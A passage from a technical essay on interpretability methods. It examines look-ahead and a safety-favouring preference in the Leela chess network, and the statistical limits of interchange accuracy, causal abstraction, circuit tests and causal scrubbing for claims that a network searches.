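However, a middle layer's favourite might be correct by luck, because the favourite changes often from layer to layer and early layers tend to favour captures, which make up 77.9% of the forgotten solutions. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles. Patching produced the same pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test, patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, which was their criterion for look-ahead. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy,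 compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

They also tested whether the right move's place as favourite depended on look-ahead. In the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move was the favourite after layer 13, they zeroed the layer-12 head's entry between the two landing squares. The right move then lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other entries and 5.8% when they zeroed only the strongest of those. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the matching control.

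These are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. I think they show that look-ahead often produces the solution that Leela then abandons, but not that it does so for every forgotten puzzle. In over half of the tested cases, the right move still ranked first after both cuts, possibly because of a pattern that requires no look-ahead.

### What pushes the solution aside

Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it. In the rest, it had already lost first place by then.

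The replacements have something in common. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, but in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play. To measure it, they used formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of the player's king. If a move *m* changes the score of feature *c* by Δ*c<sub>m</sub>*, the preference for that feature at layer *ℓ* is the average change

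$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where *π<sub>ℓ</sub>(m)* is the probability that the reading at layer *ℓ* gives to the move. On 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on creating threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse this preference. They found the direction in the activity that most increases it and pushed the activity the opposite way at every square, a technique called steering. The best setting reduced Leela's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, at the loss of 129 others. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were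 not used to choose it.

Trying many features, layers and strengths will turn up some that help by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues chose all three on a random half of the general puzzles and measured the result on the other half. Across 200 such splits, the average share solved was still 92.3%, and in 180 of them the chosen feature and layer were the opponent's threats at layer 13. Random directions, with the strength chosen in the same way, did much worse.

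A more serious concern is that puzzles favour aggressive moves. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so steering towards such moves would help even if Leela had never found the solution. Restoring lost solutions would also not explain why the steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer.

The researchers measured how well each of 31 features distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates. Features that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. The opponent's threats were the largest outlier, working much better than this relation predicts. The safety of the player's own king, which seems like the most direct measure of caution, worked only slightly better than predicted.

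Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set, but it hardly changed the probability of the right move in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. This suggests that steering mainly weakened whatever displaces the solution, and did not help Leela find it.

Together, these results are good evidence that a preference correlated with safety displaces many solutions. They do not show how the network implements that preference. Sandmann and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that the Stockfish formulas are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents and cover just one move ahead. Forgotten puzzles occur in several other Leela networks, but the look-ahead and steering experiments were run on only one network.

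Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mistake to the network putting too much weight on defending around one of White's pawns. This is a single position, but a mate in one requires so little look-ahead that its difficulty can hardly explain the mistake.

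Leela was not trained to choose the safe move either. Its policy learns to match how often the search program visits each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the right move. The final layer probably applies a preference that works well in ordinary games, since the full network plays far better than the policy read from layer 13. Forgotten puzzles are also fairly rare outside the filtered set. Judging by the steering results, there were about 450 among the 10,000 general puzzles.

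### Why a split by input fails here

A combined model of the kind that Pîslar and colleagues propose would assign each forgotten puzzle to either look-ahead or a heuristic. With a puzzle assigned to look-ahead, the model would predict a move that Leela does not play. Assigning the puzzle to the preference for safe play could give the move Leela does play, but it would also imply that the look-ahead variables are inactive. Patching the third move's landing square should then have no effect, but it usually does.

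Both contribute to the same decision, as in the weighted mixtures of algorithms described earlier. Suppose that Leela is choosing between a sacrifice and a quiet move. If look-ahead finds a mate, it adds 2 to the log odds of the sacrifice, and otherwise it adds nothing. The preference for safe play subtracts 1 in some positions and 3 in others, perhaps because the player's king is more exposed. These numbers are invented, but they lead to the following probabilities for the sacrifice:

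| Subtracted for safety | Look-ahead finds no mate | Look-ahead finds a mate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 27% |

Look-ahead works in the same way and adds the same amount in both kinds of position, although the moves alone would suggest that the network looks ahead in the first kind and relies on a heuristic in the second. The boundary between the two kinds is where the influences of look-ahead and the heuristic balance, and both are still active there.

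That boundary would also be hard to state in advance. A sacrifice doesn't reliably distinguish a forgotten puzzle from a solved one. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones involve a sacrifice.

The real influences may not simply add. Cutting the attention entry in the same puzzles with and without steering would test this. If look-ahead and the preference add, the cut should lower the log odds by the same amount both times. A split by input cannot describe the forgotten puzzles in which both influences are active. It could still be correct elsewhere, because Leela may not look ahead at all in easy positions, which the filters removed.

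The chess network also differs from the Sokoban network, where a preference for straight lines affects moves by influencing the plan. Leela's preference for safe play acts largely after look-ahead has raised the right move's score, so look-ahead cannot correct it.

### Counting moves or measuring shifts

A score that counts only the final move can miss look-ahead completely. Suppose that, in the invented example, an alignment has correctly located the variable for whether look-ahead finds a mate. Half the positions contain a mate. The algorithm plays the sacrifice exactly when there is a mate, so after a swap its move should depend on whether the source position contains one.

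Where safety subtracts 1, the network follows the source every time, so IIA is 100%. Where safety subtracts 3, the network never plays the sacrifice, so it agrees with the algorithm only when the source has no mate. IIA is then 50%, the same as if the network ignored the variable. Yet in both cases, replacing "no mate" with "mate" raises the log odds by 2. IIA can therefore miss the effect of a search when a strong heuristic outweighs it, and can also miss a heuristic that is too weak to change the move.

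This happens in Leela too. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the attention entry between the two landing squares lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log odds. Leela would not have played the move in either case, so a test of the chosen move would show no effect.

Such shifts matter even when the chosen move stays the same. In the complete engine, the search program uses the network's probabilities to decide which moves to explore first, so it explores a move at 5.8% sooner than one at 1.0%. When limited to eight positions, the engine found the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 800 positions it did so in 97.8%. The network's estimate of who will win also reflects more than its top-ranked move. On forgotten puzzles, its estimate of the player's winning chance averaged 21.6%. When Sandmann and colleagues reconstructed this figure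 from the possible next moves, over half of it came from the right move, although the network never ranked that move first.

A large shift in log odds can be one that rarely matters in practice. A fall from 0.1% to 0.02% changes the log odds by 1.6, almost as much as a fall from 5.8% to 1.0%. Most algorithms also predict an answer, not the size of a shift. Jenner and colleagues tested whether patching makes the best move less likely. That could happen for many reasons, so their result depends on the comparison with other squares. A stricter test would insert activity that represents a different third move and check whether the first move that leads to it becomes more likely.

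That test should use the moves' raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities. In the two-line puzzles that Cruz studied, if the network compares the lines only at the output, patching one line would leave the other move's raw score unchanged. If that score also changed, the lines would be affecting each other inside the network.

Researchers can also count correct moves at an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues cut the attention entry and checked the top-ranked move after layer 13. The right move still ranked first there, so losing look-ahead could change the answer. The same cut would not have changed a count of Leela's correct final moves, because Leela already failed every one of these puzzles.

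## What interchange accuracy would justify calling a network a searcher

Counting final answers can hide a search, as it did in the chess network, and can give very different networks the same score, as it did for the two that scored 75% on shallow and deep trees. Suppose a path-finding network runs backward chaining perfectly on 80% of the test inputs and guesses on the rest. If the base and the source both come from the 80%, a swap works as the algorithm predicts. Otherwise, the result matches the prediction half the time by chance. Both inputs come from the 80% in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of swaps, and half of the other 36% adds 18 points, so the IIA is 82%.

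Another network might follow backward chaining loosely on every input, so that a random 18% of swaps fail. Its IIA is also 82%. We call this the noisy network, and the one that searches on 80% of inputs the split network.

The split network's score depends heavily on the test set. If *p* is the share of inputs on which it searches and *c* is the chance level,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = p^2 + (1-p^2)\,c$$

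The split network scores 95% when 95% of the inputs are easy and 62.5% when half are, although the network is the same. The noisy network scores 82% in both cases. A test set can be mostly easy without anyone choosing the inputs dishonestly. One like the "naïve" graphs of Saparov and colleagues, for example, would contain very few hard problems.

### Splitting the score by problem length

The two networks look different as soon as the experimenter separates the swaps by the difficulty of the base and the source:

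| Base | Source | Share of swaps | Split network | Noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 64% | 100% | 82% |
| Easy | Hard | 16% | 50% | 82% |
| Hard | Easy | 16% | 50% | 82% |
| Hard | Hard | 4% | 50% | 82% |

To see how far a score exceeds guessing, one can subtract the chance level and rescale the result so that a perfect score is still 100%:

$$\text{corrected IIA} = \frac{\mathrm{IIA} - c}{1 - c}$$

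The correction gives both networks 64% when applied to the pooled scores, so it doesn't distinguish them on its own. When applied to each row, it gives the split network 100% for easy pairs and 0% for all the others, and the noisy network 64% in every row.

The chance level can differ between rows, because swaps that should change nothing may be more common on long problems than on short ones. About 75% of the swaps in the Boolean task of Pîslar and colleagues are of this kind. Reporting accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not would guard against this. If the swapped activity has no effect on the network's output, the network scores zero on swaps that should change the answer. Accuracy on the other swaps matters when there are only two possible answers, because a swap that merely disturbs the network could then flip the answer to the predicted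 one.

The mixed rows can also help decide whether a search runs short or the network switches to a heuristic. If swaps from easy sources into hard bases succeed but swaps in the other direction fail, the later layers would still be using the goal's parent on hard problems, but the network would be computing it incorrectly. This would favour a search that runs short.

### Approximate abstraction

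Strictly speaking, an algorithm either is a causal abstraction of a network or is not. To allow for degrees, Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction, which requires three choices: a measure of similarity between the state the network reaches and the state the algorithm predicts, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. In symbols, the degree of abstraction is

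$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(N_i),\,A_{\omega(i)}\big)\,\big]$$

Here *N<sub>i</sub>* is the state of the network after intervention *i*, and *τ* translates it into the algorithm's variables. *A<sub>ω(i)</sub>* is the state of the algorithm after the matching intervention. IIA is the special case in which the similarity is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average.

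An average error can differ from the error in every individual case. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that adds whole numbers and a simplified version that uses only multiples of ten. The simplified version treats 17 + 25 as 10 + 20 and gets 30, whereas the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. It makes this mistake whenever the last digits add to 10 or more, which happens for 45% of pairs. The average error is therefore 4.5, but every answer is either right or off by 10.

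*Approximate Causal Abstractions* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the maximum distance, which would be 10 in this example, instead of an average. With IIA, each swap either agrees or fails, so one failure gives the same worst-case score as a million. The perfect sets in the early language experiments follow the same strict rule. A compromise is to average within each combination of problem lengths and report the lowest average, which is 50% for the split network and 82% for the noisy one.

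Interchange accuracy can depend as much on how the interventions are chosen as on the network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept only the 256 units whose activity varied most in a 512-unit layer. Each trial took two images and swapped each of these units with a fixed probability in both networks. The full and simplified networks gave the same answer in 69% of trials when that probability was 50%, and in 99% when it was 10%. Swapping a tenth of the units probably leaves most answers unchanged, in which case the 10% test mainly measures whether the simplified network can classify ordinary images.

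The similarity measure also mattered, but only under heavy swapping. At a swap probability of 50%, one comparison gave 67% when Asiaee counted matching answers and 58% when he compared the two networks' output probabilities. In a path-finding test, choosing source trees that differ from the base by a single edge could have a similar effect to gentle swapping, since few of these swaps would change the goal's parent.

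Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm an approximate abstraction if its score exceeds a cut-off, *η*, but they do not give *η* a value. They argue that the right measure depends on the use. For safety, someone might need a description that is perfectly faithful on certain inputs and accept a rougher one on others.

Before calling a network a searcher, one could require that every swap succeed on a stated domain, that interchange accuracy exceed a fixed threshold, that the search algorithm do better than any rival description, or that the algorithm predict what the network does on unseen inputs.

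### Perfect on a stated domain

The claim that a network searches whenever the goal is at most five edges away could reasonably be held to a strict standard, because a single failed swap within that range counts against it. But no finite test can rule out all failures. If *n* randomly chosen swaps all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so after 1,000 successes it could still be about 0.3%.

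A perfect result can also support the wrong description. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the input. They looked for the final answer in the middle of the network and found a location with an IIA of about 78%. They then tested which inputs could be swapped with each other and searched for groups in which at least 98% of pairs worked in both directions. "A and B" was always false in one group and always true in the other. Swaps worked well within both groups but poorly between them.

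The location held C. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so swaps cannot distinguish the two. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always "true", so swaps within that group test nothing because they cannot fail. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a location that holds only C should have an IIA of 81%, close to the measured figure. If an experimenter had limited the original description to inputs where "A and B" is false, it would have scored nearly perfectly on three quarters of the inputs while still naming the wrong variable.

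Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, so the description's domain extends beyond the inputs already tested. They applied this method to the claim that the language model Gemma 2 answers questions about a list by storing the position of the relevant clause. Over all inputs, only 24% of pairs could be swapped successfully in both directions. When a simple rule limited the domain to the first three and the last of ten clauses, the figure on new inputs was 81%. A classifier that used the model's internal activity raised it to 97%. But applying that classifier requires running the model, so its domain is harder to state in advance than a list of positions.

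### Above a fixed threshold

No generally accepted threshold for IIA seems to exist as of December 2026, and recent work does not appear to have proposed one. Asiaee gives 90%, 95% and 99% as examples of targets an experimenter might choose. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses 98% as a setting for its search, and Pîslar and colleagues use minimum scores from 80% to 100% to show how strength changes with faithfulness. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

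No single accuracy threshold would work for every experiment. Every candidate description of the Boolean task passed a threshold of 80%, and with flexible alignment maps, even random networks reached 100% accuracy. A threshold is meaningful only once the experimenter has fixed the inputs, the kind of swap, the alignment method and the chance level.

Within a stated domain, it is more natural to compare interchange accuracy with the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs than with a round number. If a network solves 99.7% of problems but only 90% of swaps give the predicted answer, the description is missing something, even if 90% was the chosen threshold. Some of the gap may arise because swaps can put the network into unusual states, but an experimenter who claims this should show it.

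Any threshold also requires an estimate of the sampling error. Asiaee gives a simple bound: to know the score to within *ε* with confidence 1 − *δ*, it is enough to run

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

randomly chosen swaps. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this comes to 738. A table that separates 13 distances in the base and 13 in the source has 169 cells, so filling it to this precision takes about 125,000 swaps. That is feasible for a small network, but the experimenter would have to generate the rarer long problems deliberately.

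The bound assumes independent trials. A million swaps among 1,000 trees still involve only 1,000 trees, and the result may not hold for others. The bound also assumes that the experimenter chose the number of swaps beforehand. An experimenter who checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good will overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. One such method rules out a candidate value for the score once a gambler betting against it would have multiplied her stake twentyfold. For the simplified digit network under gentle swapping, this method needed 64 trials to establish a score of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for a method that ignores how much the results vary.

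The experimenter may also want to test more often the swaps that are likely to fail. The average stays correct if the experimenter weights each result by the swap's probability under the original distribution, divided by its probability under the new sampling scheme. In Asiaee's tests, this kind of sampling was better at finding failures than at confirming a high score.

Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the score further. The simplest correction divides *δ* by the number of places tried. With 1,000 swaps and 36 places, this widens the margin from 4.3 to 6.0 percentage points. Such corrections are uncommon. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers who search for the parts of a network behind a behaviour seldom report uncertainty or check whether their results are stable. Even a precise estimate of the score does not show that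 the description captures the network's causal structure, as Asiaee acknowledges.

### Better than the best rival description

A high score is more convincing if other plausible descriptions score much lower on the same swaps. Suppose backward chaining and the leaf check predict the same answer after 90% of swaps. A network that follows only the leaf check would then match backward chaining 90% of the time. Raising the threshold to 95% would exclude this network, but it would also exclude one that searches slightly unreliably. The 10% of swaps on which the predictions differ are a better test, because the network that follows only the leaf check never matches backward chaining on them.

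Running both descriptions on the same swaps also makes small differences easier to detect. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, two simplified networks differed by 3.3 percentage points. The simple bound's margin of 6.7 points was too wide to tell which was better, but the betting method's margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows how much interventions can add to observations. It lists 64 candidate descriptions of a network for a task with handwritten digits, all of which fit everything observable in ordinary runs. For any description chosen from observations alone, however many, there is a network that fits the same observations but for which the description mispredicts at least 36% of the interventions. Interchange interventions can eliminate candidates, and if one of the 64 is correct, those that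 remain predict the network's output on all the allowed interventions.

The main weakness of comparing rival descriptions is that the best one may not be among them. Backward chaining may score much higher than the leaf check and still score lower than a description nobody has tried, such as distances on an internal map. A fair comparison should include the best heuristics found in similar networks. It should also give each description an equally flexible alignment, since allowing a flexible map for one and only a plain rotation for the other would decide the result in advance.

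### Predictive on unseen inputs

Two descriptions may agree on all the available inputs but differ on others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model that might choose grammatical gender directly or infer it from a person's profession. Both readings are reproducible, and we can decide between them only by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar data.

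In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made such predictions for 270 small transformers. The networks judged whether strings of brackets were valid, and two rules fit the training data. Under one, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the other, the brackets must also be properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as ")(". Some networks followed the counting rule, some came close to the nesting rule, and others behaved somewhere in between.

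Another 18 networks used a cruder heuristic on these strings, judging them by the first bracket alone. They could not have used it on familiar strings, because it accepts about half of the invalid ones. A hybrid network could therefore pass every interchange test on familiar problems while containing a heuristic that it uses only on unfamiliar ones.

To predict which rule a network would follow on new strings, the researchers looked at its attention on familiar ones. Some heads distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, which can happen only if the nesting is wrong. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so its absence is much weaker evidence that a network doesn't follow the rule.

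The researchers also tested the prediction on held-out networks. In pairs where only one network followed the nesting rule, the presence of a head ranked the two correctly about 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. A baseline that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and one training setting did better, at 95%. But when the held-out networks had a combination of layers and training setting that the predictor had not seen, the baseline fell to 54%, while the presence of a head still ranked 73% of pairs correctly. The internal evidence therefore added most when the predictor had not seen similar networks.

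However, a feature that predicts a rule does not necessarily help carry it out. When the researchers forced the heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely than before. This type of head predicts the rule but works against it. The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, so a causal test on short, familiar problems may be a poor guide to what matters on long ones.

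Li and colleagues conclude that prediction is a worthwhile aim even without a faithful account of the mechanism. Prediction may be enough for someone who only wants to know when a network will fail, but it doesn't justify calling the network a searcher. That is a claim about the network's intermediate steps, and a good heuristic can predict outputs well without matching those steps. The standards work best together. An experimenter can fix the alignment on one set of trees, then write down what backward chaining and its rivals predict for swaps on new trees of different shapes and sizes before running the swaps.

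### Statistical tests of circuits

Researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, performs a certain task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for such claims. Three of them are strict:

1. *Equivalence.* The circuit on its own and the full network should each do better than the other about equally often.
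2. *Independence.* After the removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full network.
3. *Minimality.* Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the experimenter has added to it.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. The two from transformers built from a known program passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained transformers, one for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests of independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. One of these handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next two digits must be greater than 73. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections without making it less faithful.

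Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they were far from arbitrary. But damage from removal was an unreliable measure. When the researchers replaced the removed activity with activity from a similar sentence, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more harm than removing the entire model.

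Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not rule the claim out, so a circuit can pass more easily when there is less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. The tests also show where a network performs a task, not how, so a circuit made entirely of heuristics could pass all of them.

The comparison with random circuits is still a useful idea for interchange experiments. A reported IIA should come with the scores that the same procedure reaches when there is nothing to find, such as in an untrained network. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies this idea to selecting attention heads. It repeats the whole selection procedure under the assumption that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable, and checks whether the real result stands out from the repeats. If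 it does, selection alone is unlikely to explain the result, but other sets of heads, including smaller ones, may also work. For a learned alignment, the equivalent would be to repeat the search for layers and rotations with the algorithm's predictions shuffled.

### When causal scrubbing accepts a false hypothesis

Under causal scrubbing, a correct hypothesis should recover all of the network's performance, so the method might seem to avoid the problem of choosing a threshold. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examines the method on small artificial programs whose workings are known, and it often works well. One program adds four digits in a certain order. Across hypotheses with all 24 orders, the loss rose as the hypotheses became more wrong.

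But a false hypothesis can also recover 100% of the performance. In one example, a program should add up a list of numbers, but its result is always 2 too high. The last number in each list is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Scrubbing therefore replaces it with the last number of another list. In a quarter of cases, this changes 1 to −1 and the error disappears. In another quarter, it changes −1 to 1 and the error grows to 4. In the remaining half, nothing changes. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis passes.

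Comparing the program's exact answers before and after each exchange would have exposed the mistake, because half of the answers change. The post recommends looking at individual inputs for the same reason. Such cancellation is most likely when a network gives many wrong answers, since an exchange can then improve some of them. It therefore probably doesn't explain the results of Brinkmann and colleagues on short paths, where the network is almost always right. It would be a greater concern for a hybrid network on problems that its search cannot solve.

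Scrubbing also cannot distinguish between procedures that compute the same result if the hypothesis does not specify the procedure. The hypothesis "this part of the network sorts the list" is correct for every sorting method. The hypothesis "these layers find the first step towards the goal" would pass whether the network used backward chaining, an internal map, or a leaf check on trees where that check happens to be right. Passing is evidence of search only if the hypothesis specifies the intermediate nodes and where the network stores each one.

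### What a defensible report would state

No interchange accuracy pooled across problems justifies calling a network a searcher, because a score of 95% could mean that the network searches on nearly all problems or only that the test set has few hard ones. Researchers should also report how much the interchange changes the log odds of the predicted answer, since a heuristic may outweigh the search and keep the output from changing.

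A claim that a network searches should name the algorithm, the intermediate variable, the place in the network and the domain, which should be fixed before the final test. For a network that climbs trees, the evidence might resemble the following example, whose numbers are invented. The experimenter trains an alignment for the goal's parent on one set of trees and tests it on another. When both goals are three to five edges from the root, the network's answer matches backward chaining in 98% of 5,000 swaps on which the leaf check predicts a different answer. Without swaps, the network is right 99% of the time on these trees. An alignment trained the same way gets 51% in an untrained network, and about the same when trained to make the goal's parent control an arbitrary answer. Swapping the node two edges above the goal works equally well, which is evidence that the network climbs more than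 one step.

Interchange accuracy is 70% for goals six to eight edges away and no better than chance beyond that. These results would justify saying that the network searches by backward chaining, but only if the claim is limited to goals three to five edges away. For longer paths, the report should give the accuracy at each distance and list the alternative descriptions the experimenter tried, including any that did better than backward chaining.
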